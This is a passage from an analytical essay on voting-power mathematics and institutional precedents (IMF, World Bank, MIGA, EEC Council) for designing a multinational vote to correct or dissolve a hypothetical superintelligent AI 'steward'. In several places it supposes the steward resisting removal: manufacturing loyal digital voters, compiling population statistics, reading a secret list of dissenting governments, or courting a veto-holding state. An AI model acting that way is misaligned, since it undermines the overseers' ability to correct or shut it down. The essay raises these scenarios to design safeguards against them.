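Under the square-root rule, India would have about 4.6 per cent of the votes, China 4.5 per cent and the United States 2.2 per cent, by a rough sum over all 193 UN members. The seven states that have 51 per cent of the votes by population would have about 19 per cent. A bare majority would take about three dozen of the largest states. India and China together could no longer block a motion that needs two-thirds of the votes.

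Penrose also considered requiring two counts for every decision, one by population and one by country. In a 1952 book quoted by Życzkowski and Słomczyński, he concluded that this would favour large countries. By then the Cold War had ended hopes of a federal world government. According to Machover, scholars forgot the square-root rule until Banzhaf rediscovered the reasoning behind it in the 1960s. Governments have shown little interest in the rule since, though Poland campaigned for it in the EU in 2007.

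### The Jagiellonian compromise

Penrose's result concerns power, but a charter can only assign weights, and the board with 50, 49 and 1 votes shows how far apart the two can be. Giving states the square root of their populations as weights would not by itself give them power in that proportion. Karol Życzkowski, a physicist, and Wojciech Słomczyński, a mathematician, both at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, dealt with this by choosing the threshold to fit the weights. They set out the idea in 2004, in *Voting in the European Union*. If w₁ to wₙ are the members' shares of the total weight, the best threshold T is approximately

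T = ½ × (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

The formula comes from treating each state's vote as a coin toss. The yes votes then make up half of the weight on average, and their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is half the square root of the sum of squared shares, so the threshold lies exactly one standard deviation above the average. A bell curve has no curvature at that point, so a state with twice the weight has almost exactly twice the chance of tipping the result. A lower threshold gives large states more power than their weights imply, and a higher one gives them less.

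The best threshold was 62.0 per cent for the EU of 25 members and 61.5 per cent for 27. The media called the scheme the "Jagiellonian compromise" because it would have given the largest EU states more power than the Treaty of Nice, which set the rules at the time, but less than the Treaty of Lisbon, which replaced them. Życzkowski and Słomczyński also derived an approximation that needs only the number of members, M. Averaged over random distributions of population, the best threshold is about ½ + 1/√(πM), which gives 54 per cent for 193 states. The full formula gives between 55 and 56 per cent with actual populations, which are more unequal than a typical random draw. Petróczy's similar calculation for the IMF, which has different weights, gives 58 or 59 per cent.

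With a threshold one standard deviation above the average, about one motion in six would pass if states voted at random, however many states belonged to the assembly. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, which develops the same scheme, also reports that the body's ability to act does not decline as membership grows. In the General Assembly, a two-thirds motion would pass about once in 600,000 random votes. Under the model of shared alarm, a square-root assembly would pass a motion to dissolve the steward about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the General Assembly.

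The best threshold in this sense matches power to weight. A designer worried mainly about dissolving a sound steward might want a higher one. Machover, who supports the square-root rule, advises its advocates not to insist on a precise threshold. A lower threshold gives citizens more total influence and reduces the number of decisions that most citizens oppose. A higher one protects the status quo and gives each government more power to block, which governments usually care about most. He notes that for the EU's 27 members, square-root weights keep citizens' influence nearly equal at any threshold from about 55 to 69 per cent. The EU council's ability to pass anything falls quickly as the threshold rises and becomes "dangerously small" at about 73 per cent.

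A world assembly would have less room to set its threshold above half. With 193 members, the total weight of the yes votes in random voting would usually be closer to half, so a two-thirds threshold lies about three standard deviations above the average instead of one and a half. On the same bell-curve approximation, a motion would pass about once in 900 random votes, and India and China would have little more than half the power expected from their weights. States that wanted both a square-root formula and the Assembly's two-thirds threshold would have to adjust the weights.

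The compromise would be fairly easy to explain, apart from its threshold. Machover points out that most people understand voting weight, while few understand voting power, and that anyone can check a square root. Justifying the threshold requires mathematics that few voters or ministers know. That could be a serious problem if a motion to dissolve the steward failed with 55 per cent of the votes in favour.

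### Do people vote independently?

Penrose's square-root rule assumes that citizens vote like independent coin tosses. In a referendum of N such voters, the expected gap between the two sides is √(2N/π) votes. Penrose also derived the rule from this gap, arguing that a government represents only the surplus of its majority over its minority, which grows with the square root of population. The expected gap would be about 15,000 votes out of 349 million in the United States, or 0.004 per cent, and about 30,000 votes in China, but real national votes are almost never that close.

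Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that citizens vote independently, using US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. If the assumption held, the winning margin, as a percentage, would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, an exponent of −0.5. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16 for presidential votes and roughly −0.1 across all the elections, so margins were nearly as wide in large electorates as in small ones. They concluded that one voter's chance of being decisive falls almost in proportion to population, as N to the power of −0.9, and that proportional weights are therefore "basically fair". With that exponent, China should have about 3.5 times the power of the United States.

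They attribute this to events such as recessions and scandals, which move millions of voters in the same direction. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have been about six times easier to predict than Vermont's, but it was not. They also subtracted the national swing from each presidential election and reassigned the 435 congressional districts to states at random, which removed whatever the districts of a state or region had in common. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's assumption requires. So the mathematics is sound, but the assumption that voters decide independently is wrong, at least in these elections.

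Życzkowski and Słomczyński concede that the square-root rule's assumption that citizens vote independently does not hold exactly. They note that if everyone in each country voted the same way, a citizen's influence at home would fall as 1/N, where N is the country's population. But they doubt that anyone can write a better model into a constitution, because the correlations between votes differ from issue to issue and change over time. They also cite work by the mathematician Werner Kirsch suggesting that the correlations tend to weaken. This is a reasonable defence for a council that votes on thousands of matters over decades. But an override vote is a single decision made after something alarming has happened, and people would probably be less likely to make up their minds separately than in almost any other vote.

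Gelman and colleagues studied American and European elections, all with electorates far smaller than India's or China's. No one has data on how opinion about dissolving a steward would spread within a country of 1.4 billion people, or between countries.

If voters in the same country are not independent, the best alternative to square-root weights depends on the aim of the voting rule. Beisbart and Bovens (2007), whose results Petróczy summarises, compared two ideals. A utilitarian wants the rule that gives people the most benefit in total, and an egalitarian wants everyone to expect the same benefit. If the interests of people in the same country are unrelated, square-root weights are best by both standards. If everyone in a country has identical interests, the utilitarian should choose weights proportional to population, and the egalitarian should choose equal weights. Equal weights are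 egalitarian in this case because the citizens of a country win or lose together, so a Tuvaluan can expect to win as often as an Indian only if their countries have equal votes.

That gives the General Assembly's rule of one vote per country a defence that doesn't depend on sovereignty. The defence applies best to a steward that treats whole countries as units. If the steward decided which countries received fusion plants, for example, nearly everyone in a country would gain or lose together. A designer would then have to choose between the largest total benefit and equal expected benefit for each person, and modelling votes as coin tosses wouldn't settle that choice.

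*On the Weights of Nations*, by Barberà and Jackson, finds that the voting rule with the greatest total benefit weights each country by both its population and the pattern of agreement within it, and keeps the status quo unless enough weighted votes favour change. An override vote that keeps the AI steward in place by default works the same way, but the threshold makes sense only if the status quo was tolerable to begin with.

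Penrose's calculation covers only yes-or-no votes. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017) extends the analysis to decisions along a scale. This suits corrections of the steward, such as limiting how much of the world's computing power it may use, better than dissolution. In the model, each citizen has a preferred point on the scale, and each delegate adopts the preference of their country's median voter. The assembly then chooses the weighted median of the delegates' preferences, which no alternative can beat.

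The square-root rule also follows if citizens' preferences are independent draws from one distribution. The middle voter of a large country is then almost always close to the centre of world opinion, while the middle voter of a small country tends to be further away. A delegate close to the centre is more likely to be the one whose preference prevails. For the same weight, the delegate of a country with four times the population is about twice as likely to prevail. Doubling that delegate's weight therefore gives the larger country four times the influence, so each of its citizens has as much influence as a citizen of the smaller country.

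Kurz and colleagues call the square-root finding "fragile". If people in the same country share an influence that shifts all their preferences together, such as a national history or a free press, the median voters of large countries differ from the centre about as much as those of small ones. Large countries then lose the advantage of having a median voter closer to the centre, and proportional weights become fair. With supermajority thresholds, the aim should be to make each country's Shapley-Shubik index proportional to its population.

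Very little shared influence is enough to produce this result. Suppose that opinions within each country follow a bell curve, and that whole countries differ from one another by only a tenth as much as individuals do. In a large assembly with a simple-majority threshold, the weights that equalise influence are within 1 per cent of proportional to population, even for countries as different in size as Tuvalu and the United States. Countries' opinions of a superintelligence almost certainly differ by more than that, particularly if it has treated them differently.

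On this evidence, states that want every citizen to have equal influence should choose votes roughly proportional to population. The square-root rule may still appeal as a compromise between counting people and counting countries, and it would prevent India and China from blocking an override by themselves. These are political arguments, and Penrose's proof does not strengthen them when voters are not independent.

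Neither formula can give equal influence to people whose governments don't consult them. Kurz and colleagues assume that each delegate follows the middle voter at home and set aside the reasons why a delegate might not. In a dictatorship, a citizen's chance of changing the government's position is practically zero, and a larger voting weight doesn't change that. Counting the population of such a country gives its ruler more votes without giving its citizens any say in how they are cast. The coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers would avoid this problem, but it would exclude those citizens altogether.

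### Fixed or updated weights

Any formula based on population needs a date on which to count people. Forethought recommends fixing the weights permanently at the start. It argues that after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes were updated to match population, the country that grew fastest could seize control of the project.

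A steward would make the danger worse, because it might run the data centres where digital citizens lived or advise the governments deciding whether to admit them. If a state could register software as voters, the steward could perhaps supply enough loyal citizens to survive a vote on its own removal. A charter could count only biological people, but that would deny a vote to digital minds that might deserve one, and it would not stop a state from using artificial wombs to increase its population.

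Under the square-root rule, a country would still gain votes by growing, but it would have to quadruple its population to double them. It could also double its combined votes by splitting into four equally populous states, which would gain it nothing if votes were proportional to population. Fixing the weights would prevent both kinds of gain, provided that the charter also fixed how successor states inherit them.

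Forethought acknowledges that weights that begin in proportion to population and never change could end up very far from it. Ordinary demographic change would be enough to cause this. Worldometer puts annual population growth at 3.2 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and -0.2 per cent in China. If those rates lasted for 25 years under fixed weights, voting weight per citizen in the Congo would fall from equal to China's to about 43 per cent of it. Faster growth after AGI would widen the gap.

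The interim arrangement that Forethought wants would limit the drift. But states due to lose votes would have reason to delay or refuse a renegotiation, and an outdated distribution can last a long time, as it has with the permanent members of the Security Council. A charter could instead schedule updates in advance and cap how much any state could gain at each one. States would then gain little from an artificial surge but would still get credit for ordinary growth.

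Someone would also have to count each country's population. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the population of the United States at 347.8 million at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million below Worldometer's estimate for 2026, although both draw on UN figures. Some of the gap comes from the later date, but it is about 130 times the population of Tuvalu, so routine choices about statistics would move more votes than many small states have. Whoever produced the official figures would need to be independent of the steward, which might otherwise compile them.

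In a published reply to Forethought, a reader objects that fixed national weights only move the problem inside each country. A faction within a democracy could outgrow its opponents and take over the national government, along with the country's share of the global vote. The reader adds that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. National elections might turn into contests over the steward, much as state politics in the United States already follows federal politics. The system would then have a single point of failure, and the reader recommends designing for many simultaneous failures, especially ones with a common cause.

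The objection is good, though fixed weights limit what such a faction could win. Under a proportional formula, a faction that took over India's government would get 17.8 per cent of the votes, however many voters it had created to do so. Fixed weights would offer little protection against a movement that took over dozens of governments this way, or against a steward that helped it.

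## Votes by economic size: the IMF and the World Bank

The United States would have 0.5 per cent of the votes on a steward if every country had an equal vote, and 4.2 per cent if votes were shared out by population. It has 16.49 per cent in the IMF, which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. The IMF and the World Bank have shared out votes mainly by the size of members' economies since 44 governments designed them at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept an AI project without weighted votes, and these two institutions show the kind of weighting it has accepted.

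Each IMF member pays in a subscription, its quota, and has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of it, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. (The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, valued against a basket of five currencies.) A member with a larger quota has to pay in more, but it gets more votes and can normally borrow more.

### The first quotas

In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official who was designing the fund, asked Raymond Mikesell, an economist on his staff, for a formula to set the quotas. By Mikesell's later account, White told him to use each country's gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade, and left the weights to him. White had already decided that the United States should have about $2.9 billion, the United Kingdom and its colonies about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than the United Kingdom, and China somewhat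 less again. He did not care where France ranked. President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had agreed on this order for the United States and its main military allies.

The American figure also had a domestic reason, since it matched a currency fund that the Treasury already held and could hand over without asking Congress for money.

Mikesell took four days, working with a desk calculator. Only the United States and Britain published official figures for national income, so he estimated the rest of his 34 countries from wage rates, family budgets and tax data, and he admitted to taking some liberties in order to reach the quotas White wanted. After dozens of trials he arrived at

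quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. He put China's national income at $12 billion, for example, which gave China $240 million before he counted its trade and reserves.

The formula produced $2.9 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for the United Kingdom, $763 million for the Soviet Union and $350 million for China. It put France too high, at $700 million to $800 million, and Mikesell could not find a believable income figure that would bring France below China. The Treasury's first internal list covered eleven countries and left France out. By January 1944 officials had raised China to $600 million and put France at $500 million.

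Foreign delegates asked throughout 1943 how Washington would determine the quotas. The Treasury told them which factors mattered, but not that it already had a formula. Its drafts required four-fifths of the votes to change the formula and three-quarters to change a currency's official exchange rate. The United States expected to have more than a quarter of the votes, which would have let it block either change on its own.

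States negotiating a charter for a steward would probably work in the same order, agreeing first on each state's share and then looking for variables that produce those shares. That isn't necessarily a fault, because states won't sign a treaty whose formula yields shares they find unacceptable. But a formula chosen this way is weak evidence that the shares are fair. In 2008 the IMF's members made acceptability an official aim. One of the four principles they agreed on for a new formula is that it should produce results "broadly acceptable to the membership".

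### The present formula and basic votes

The formula that members agreed in 2008 is still the official one:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Forethought defines each variable as the member's share of the total for all members. GDP, the value of everything a country produces, is a blend of 60 per cent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 per cent GDP adjusted for differences in prices, which raises the figures of poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows swing from year to year, and reserves are its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent, 0.95, is a compression factor that narrows the gaps between members, so a country whose weighted average is a hundred times another's gets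 only about 79 times the calculated share. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

These variables make sense for a lender. A country with large reserves can afford to lend, and one whose foreign income swings widely may need to borrow. Neither fact has much to do with judging a steward, so the founders of an override body would have to choose different variables. Every government would have reason to argue for those that gave it more votes. A country with many power stations might propose electricity output, and one with many programmers might propose software exports.

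The existing mixture already produces odd results. Luxembourg has 14,670 votes and Ethiopia 4,459, and Belgium has more votes than Indonesia. Openness helps to explain this, because small countries in the middle of Europe trade a great deal for their size. History is also part of the explanation, since the formula only guides negotiations and actual quotas still differ substantially from the calculated ones. Clark (2017), cited by Petróczy, found that votes in the IMF and the World Bank stayed highly unequal from 1951 to 2010 while economies converged, and that military alliances, among other things, influenced how votes were distributed.

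Basic votes, which are equal for every member, reduce the inequality slightly. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase*, puts Ethiopia's quota at 300.7 million SDRs, which gives it 3,007 votes. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes in total, so 1,452 of them are basic votes. Nauru has 1,480 votes, only 28 of which come from its quota. Across 191 members, basic votes come to about 277,000, or 5.5 per cent of the total.

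Basic votes in the IMF used to count for more. The founding treaty gave each member 250, about 11 per cent of all votes for the countries at Bretton Woods. The number stayed at 250 for more than sixty years while quotas grew many times over, so basic votes shrank to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled them and fixed their share of the total, so they now rise with quotas. Without the reform, they would now make up about 1 per cent. Leech and Leech (2006), whose work Petróczy summarises, calculated that restoring basic votes to their 1946 level would benefit poorer countries but still leave the United States with power out of proportion to its weight.

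An override charter could mix equal votes with economic votes in the same way, with a far larger share of equal votes than 5.5 per cent. The IMF's experience suggests writing that share into the charter as a percentage, because a fixed number of votes carries less weight whenever the rest of the total grows, even if nobody votes for that change.

### Power at 50 and at 85 per cent

Each IMF member has one governor, usually its finance minister or central banker, on the Board of Governors. The board decides most matters by a simple majority of votes. According to Forethought, investment decisions need 70 per cent, and amendments and changes to quotas need 85 per cent. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent.

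| Member | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.90% | 5.31% |
| France | 3.70% | 2.89% | 4.03% |
| United Kingdom | 3.70% | 2.89% | 4.03% |
| Italy | 2.78% | 2.81% | 3.02% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
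| Ethiopia | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

When a decision needs 50 per cent of the votes, the United States has a much larger share of the voting power than of the votes, while the other large members have a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. The other 190 members together hold 83.51 per cent of the votes, so in the coin-toss model their yes votes average just under 42 per cent of the total, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The American vote decides the outcome whenever those yes votes come to between 33.5 and 50 per cent, which happens about three times in four. Japan's vote decides it only when everyone else's yes votes fall within a band 6 points wide, which happens about one time in six.

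American power falls steeply as the threshold rises. At 58 per cent the United States has a Banzhaf index of 16.93 per cent, close to its weight, and no member's share of the power differs from its weight by more than about 2.7 per cent of that weight. One of Petróczy's measures of the mismatch between power and weight is smallest at 58 per cent and another at 59 per cent, slightly below the 60.91 per cent that the optimal-threshold formula gives. Half of all coalitions win at a threshold of 50 per cent, but only 26 per cent win at 58 per cent and 23 per cent at 59 per cent, so the body would act less often.

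Negotiators who bargain only over weights can misjudge whether a change helps or hurts their country. Dreyer and Schotter (1980) studied an earlier change to the IMF's treaty and found that 38 countries lost weight under it but gained Banzhaf power. A government that fought to keep its percentage in an override vote might therefore be working against its own interest without realizing it.

When a motion needs 85 per cent of the votes, the United States is the only member that can block it alone, because it has more than 15 per cent. Germany would need allies with nearly 10 per cent. The index in the table doesn't reflect this difference, since Japan, China and Germany have the same index as the United States, and France and the United Kingdom are only a hundredth of a point behind.

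The Banzhaf index hides this difference because it counts only how often a member is critical. If each state is equally likely to vote yes or no, coalitions rarely reach 85 per cent of the votes, and those that do usually have less than one percentage point to spare. Almost any member with several per cent of the votes is then critical. The United States is critical in every winning coalition, so dividing another member's index by the American one gives the share of winning coalitions in which that member is critical. That share is 97 per cent for Italy and more than 99 per cent for Germany. Coleman's power to prevent also hides the difference, since it is 1 for the United States and nearly 1 for Germany.

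The two countries' votes have different effects in the few coalitions that contain almost every member. A motion passes with 94.69 per cent if all members except Germany vote yes, but fails with 83.51 per cent if all except the United States do. The index counts these coalitions the same as all the others, although they look the most like real votes. The IMF's Executive Board, which runs its daily business, tries to reach consensus and rarely holds formal votes, and a steward that had failed badly might face nearly unanimous opposition.

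The Shapley-Shubik index, which measures power under the model of shared alarm, is about 18 per cent for the United States at an 85 per cent threshold and between 5 and 6 per cent for Germany. These two figures are estimates from the published weights and do not come from Petróczy. Petróczy does not use the Shapley-Shubik index, because Leech found that it tends to understate the largest member's influence in bodies with a few big voters and many small ones. At 85 per cent, though, it comes closer than the Banzhaf index to describing the United States' power to block a decision.

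Both measures assume that members act separately, but IMF members often act together. The 27 European Union countries hold about a quarter of the votes combined, more than the United States. Strand and Rapkin (2005), which Petróczy also reviews, found that a united European bloc could rival or surpass American influence on the Executive Board, while Asian countries would struggle to do so even if they voted together.

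### An override vote with the IMF's weights

The table shows what each threshold would mean if the IMF's members voted on dissolving the steward with their present votes. Its figures are calculated from Petróczy's weights and the IMF's published quotas, and the last two columns are approximations.

| Threshold | Fewest states that can pass a motion | Fewest that can block it | Chance of passing, coin tosses | Chance of passing, shared alarm |
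|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 58% | 13 | 6 | 1 in 4 | 42% |
| 70% | 22 | 4 | 1 in 40 | 31% |
| 85% | about 47 | 1 | roughly 1 in 400,000 | 17% |

If the threshold were 50 per cent, the nine members with the most votes (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, India and Russia) could dissolve the steward even if the other 182 objected. These nine seem unlikely to agree on much, but they probably would agree to dissolve a steward that threatened all governments. Without the United States, the other members would need about 60 per cent of their own votes to reach the threshold.

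The 70 per cent threshold removes the American veto, but the United States could still block a motion with a few allies. The United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom together have 29.86 per cent of the votes. Blocking a motion takes more than 30 per cent, so with almost any fifth country they could keep the steward in place. If the United States alone opposed dissolution, a motion would need 84 per cent of the remaining votes.

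If dissolution required 85 per cent of the votes, the United States, with 4.2 per cent of the world's people, could keep a failed steward in place by itself. The roughly 144 countries with the fewest votes could not block a dissolution even if they all voted together, because they hold slightly less than 15 per cent of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India and China together hold 13.52 per cent and could not block one either.

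Supporters of economic weights can argue that the states with the most votes would be the best able to carry out the decision. These states own most of the data centres and power stations that a dissolution might involve, and have most of the money needed to replace whatever the steward had been running. But according to Forethought, powerful states in weighted organisations are more likely to exploit weaker members, and members are less likely to comply with decisions. Low compliance could be dangerous after a vote to dissolve, since the steward might keep running if even one country went on hosting it.

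The IMF's justification for unequal votes does not transfer well to a vote on a superintelligent steward. Members with large quotas put more of their own money at risk when the fund lends. A steward might need no subscriptions and could be producing much of the world's wealth, and people would not be exposed to its decisions in proportion to their income. Under the IMF's vote shares, India would have 2.63 per cent of the votes, although it has 17.8 per cent of the world's people.

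A government that can block a correction can also influence a steward long before any vote. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading a push for both institutions to give up work on climate change, gender and social issues, and that he thought the institutions were moving in the American direction. The article does not show that the American veto caused the change. But a steward that knew one government could always protect it from correction would have a strong reason to keep that government happy.

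### Who can change the weights

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and to shift part of them towards fast-growing economies such as China's. The package could not take effect without the United States, because it included an amendment to the founding treaty, and amendments need 85 per cent of the votes. Congress had to approve the American part, so it could block the reform simply by not voting on it, and it took five years to act. On 17 December 2015 the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015) proposed giving members another six months. Congress passed the measure the next day, and the reform took effect in January 2016.

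The next increase has met the same obstacle. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota under the 16th General Review of Quotas. It takes effect only once members with at least 85 per cent of total quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, but the United States had not. The United States holds about 17.4 per cent of the quotas, so even if the other 190 members all consented, the total would reach only 82.6 per cent.

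Petróczy mistakenly writes that the increase came into effect at the end of 2024. In October 2025 the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the ministers who advise the fund, wanted to finalise it "with no further delay", according to its chair's statement (IMFC 2025). In April 2026 the G24 (2026), a group of developing countries, asked members to complete it, and the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the two institutions, pointed out that the United States had not yet ratified it. On 8 May the Executive Board extended the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The increase had still not taken effect at the end of August, when Yaregal wrote. Petróczy's error does not affect her calculations, because she used the votes now in force, including the 4,459 that Ethiopia still had in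 August.

Even a completed increase would leave each member's share unchanged, because every quota would grow by the same 50 per cent. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, explains that Brazil wants the votes redistributed and that the members with the most power do not want to give any up. Its example is Japan, which still has slightly more votes than China, although China's economy is several times larger.

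The redistribution of quota shares has moved to the 17th review. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published the Diriyah Guiding Principles, general rules for negotiating it. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, but members should avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. Members also agreed to work on a new formula because they no longer agree that the 2008 one meets its own principles. The IMFC endorsed the text the same month as a guide for the 17th review. The last principle asks members to carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner, after delays to those of 2010 and 2023.

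The IMF's treaty requires a review of quotas at least every five years, but members who would lose by a change can decline to agree to it, so a schedule alone does not keep weights up to date. If the founders of an override body wanted weights to follow economic size, they would have to make each update take effect automatically unless a special vote stopped it. A state due to receive a veto might refuse to sign such a charter, but it is easier to ask for its agreement before it has the veto.

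It would also help to set separate thresholds for changing the weights and for dissolving the steward. If the charter copied the IMF's highest threshold, 85 per cent, for both decisions, a state with more than 15 per cent of the votes could block either one. A charter could instead keep 85 per cent for changing the weights and set the threshold for dissolution at 58 or even 50. The steward could then still be removed even if the weights became badly outdated.

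The IMF collects governments' consents one by one as their parliaments approve, and its Executive Board can extend the deadline repeatedly by a simple majority of votes cast. A motion to dissolve the steward could usefully stay open in the same way, so that each new failure by the steward added a few governments to the list until it reached the threshold. The list would have to be secret, because a steward that could read it would know which governments it still had to win over. Governments that nobody can reach or recognise would count as opposed. In 2025 the IMF reported that Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent, yet their quotas remained in the total.

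### The World Bank

The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, allocates votes mostly by how much of its capital each member has subscribed, with basic votes making up about 5 per cent of the total. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, an increase in capital needs 75 per cent, an increase in the number of directors 80 per cent and an amendment 85 per cent. Changing the right to withdraw requires the agreement of every member. A state might want the same safeguard before it placed itself under a steward.

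The World Bank required 80 per cent of the votes for an amendment until the late 1980s, when Japan was buying a larger stake and the American share was about to fall below the 20 per cent needed for a veto. Members raised the threshold to 85 per cent, and the United States has kept its veto with a share now just under 16 per cent.

On the IMF's present weights, the United States can block a decision alone if the threshold is 85 per cent. At 80 per cent it would need allies with more than 3.5 per cent of the votes, a share that only Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom hold individually. An override charter that set a very high threshold to protect the steward from hasty removal could therefore give one country a veto, though a casual reader would take the extra few points for caution.

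Voting shares in the Bank have diverged from members' payments as well as from the size of their economies. Forethought quotes a complaint that they matched contributions at the founding, but that some large shareholders, above all the United States, now have more influence than their current costs would justify. Members review shareholdings periodically. They finished the report on the latest review, which began in 2025, in time for the April 2026 meeting of the Development Committee, a ministerial body of the World Bank and the IMF. According to the chair's statement (Development Committee 2026), members "acknowledged" the report, but this does not commit them to buying or selling shares.

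### Equal votes for two groups

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), another part of the World Bank Group, insures companies that invest in developing countries against political risks such as expropriation. It distributes votes more evenly. Members have votes for their shares, and "parity votes" make the totals for developed and developing countries equal.

Giving every member the same number of additional votes can equalize the totals of two groups. Suppose that 25 rich members have 6,000 votes from their shares and 150 developing members have 4,000. One extra vote for every member adds 25 votes to the rich group and 150 to the developing group, which narrows the gap by 125. After 16 extra votes each, both groups have 6,400. Within each group, members with more shares still have more votes.

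Amendments and several other important decisions at MIGA need two-thirds of the votes, cast by members with at least 55 per cent of the shares. Since the rich group and the poor group each have half the votes, neither can reach two-thirds without at least a third of the other's votes. Blocking such a decision takes more than a third of all votes, or more than 45 per cent of the shares, and no country has that much of either. In an override vote under these rules, no single government could protect a failed steward, but the rich states together could still stop the poor ones from dissolving a sound one.

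For a steward, a more relevant division than rich and poor might be between the few countries that host its computers or own the companies that built it and all other countries. Parity would give the hosts half the votes without giving any single host a veto. Much would depend on who drew the line and when. A country that built its first large data centre after the charter took effect would have to change groups, which would change the balance of votes for everybody. The United States and China might also both be in the host group and together hold most of its votes. If both wanted to keep the steward, they would need only a little help to block its removal.

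## A majority of states and a majority of people: the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, combines two of the formulas described so far. Most laws pass only if enough governments support them, counting each government once, and those governments represent enough of the EU's people. This double majority took effect in 2014. Before then, the EU and its predecessor, the European Economic Community (EEC), gave each state a fixed number of votes, which governments bargained over whenever new members joined.

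### Luxembourg's vote

The 1957 treaty that founded the EEC, reproduced in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, gave its six founding states 17 votes in the Council: four each for West Germany, France and Italy, two each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and one for Luxembourg. A measure proposed by the European Commission, the community's executive, needed a "qualified majority" of 12 votes.

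Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with a population about two hundred times smaller, but its vote could never change the result. A measure needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other five states cast exactly 11 in favour. That was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

Computing the Banzhaf index starts with counting the winning coalitions. Leaving Luxembourg aside, seven combinations of the other five states reach 12 votes. Four contain all three large states, either alone or with Belgium, the Netherlands, or both. The other three each contain two large states, Belgium, and the Netherlands. Each combination wins with or without Luxembourg, so 14 of the 64 possible coalitions win.

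France belongs to six of the seven combinations and is critical in five. It is not critical when all five states vote yes, because the other four have enough votes without it. Belgium is critical only in the three combinations that contain just two large states. Luxembourg can vote either way in each combination, so these numbers double to 10 for each large state and 6 each for Belgium and the Netherlands. The total is 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 42, which gives each large state a share of 5/21, Belgium and the Netherlands 3/21 each, and Luxembourg zero.

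If the Commission had not proposed the measure, the 12 votes had to come from at least four states. Luxembourg's vote could then change the outcome in only one case, when the three large states voted yes, Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, and Luxembourg was needed as the fourth state.

| | Votes | Times critical, Commission proposal | Banzhaf index | Times critical, other measures | Banzhaf index |
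|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 23.8% | 9 | 21.4% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 | 14.3% | 7 | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.4% |

For the budget of the European Social Fund, the treaty used different weights, roughly in line with what each state paid in: 32 each for Germany and France, 20 for Italy, 8 for Belgium, 7 for the Netherlands and 1 for Luxembourg, with a threshold of 67. Luxembourg had no power there either, because the other states' weights could not add up to exactly 66. But it kept a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity.

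When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg was given 2 of the 58 votes, with a threshold of 41, according to the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Its share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, yet it could now decide some votes. After Greece joined, according to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, Luxembourg had as much voting power as Denmark and Ireland, which had three votes each. They complain that governments several times devised such systems without consulting experts. Anyone drafting an override charter with votes rounded to small whole numbers could make the same mistake with a small state, but they can check for it by computer before anybody signs.

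### Informal vetoes and bargained weights

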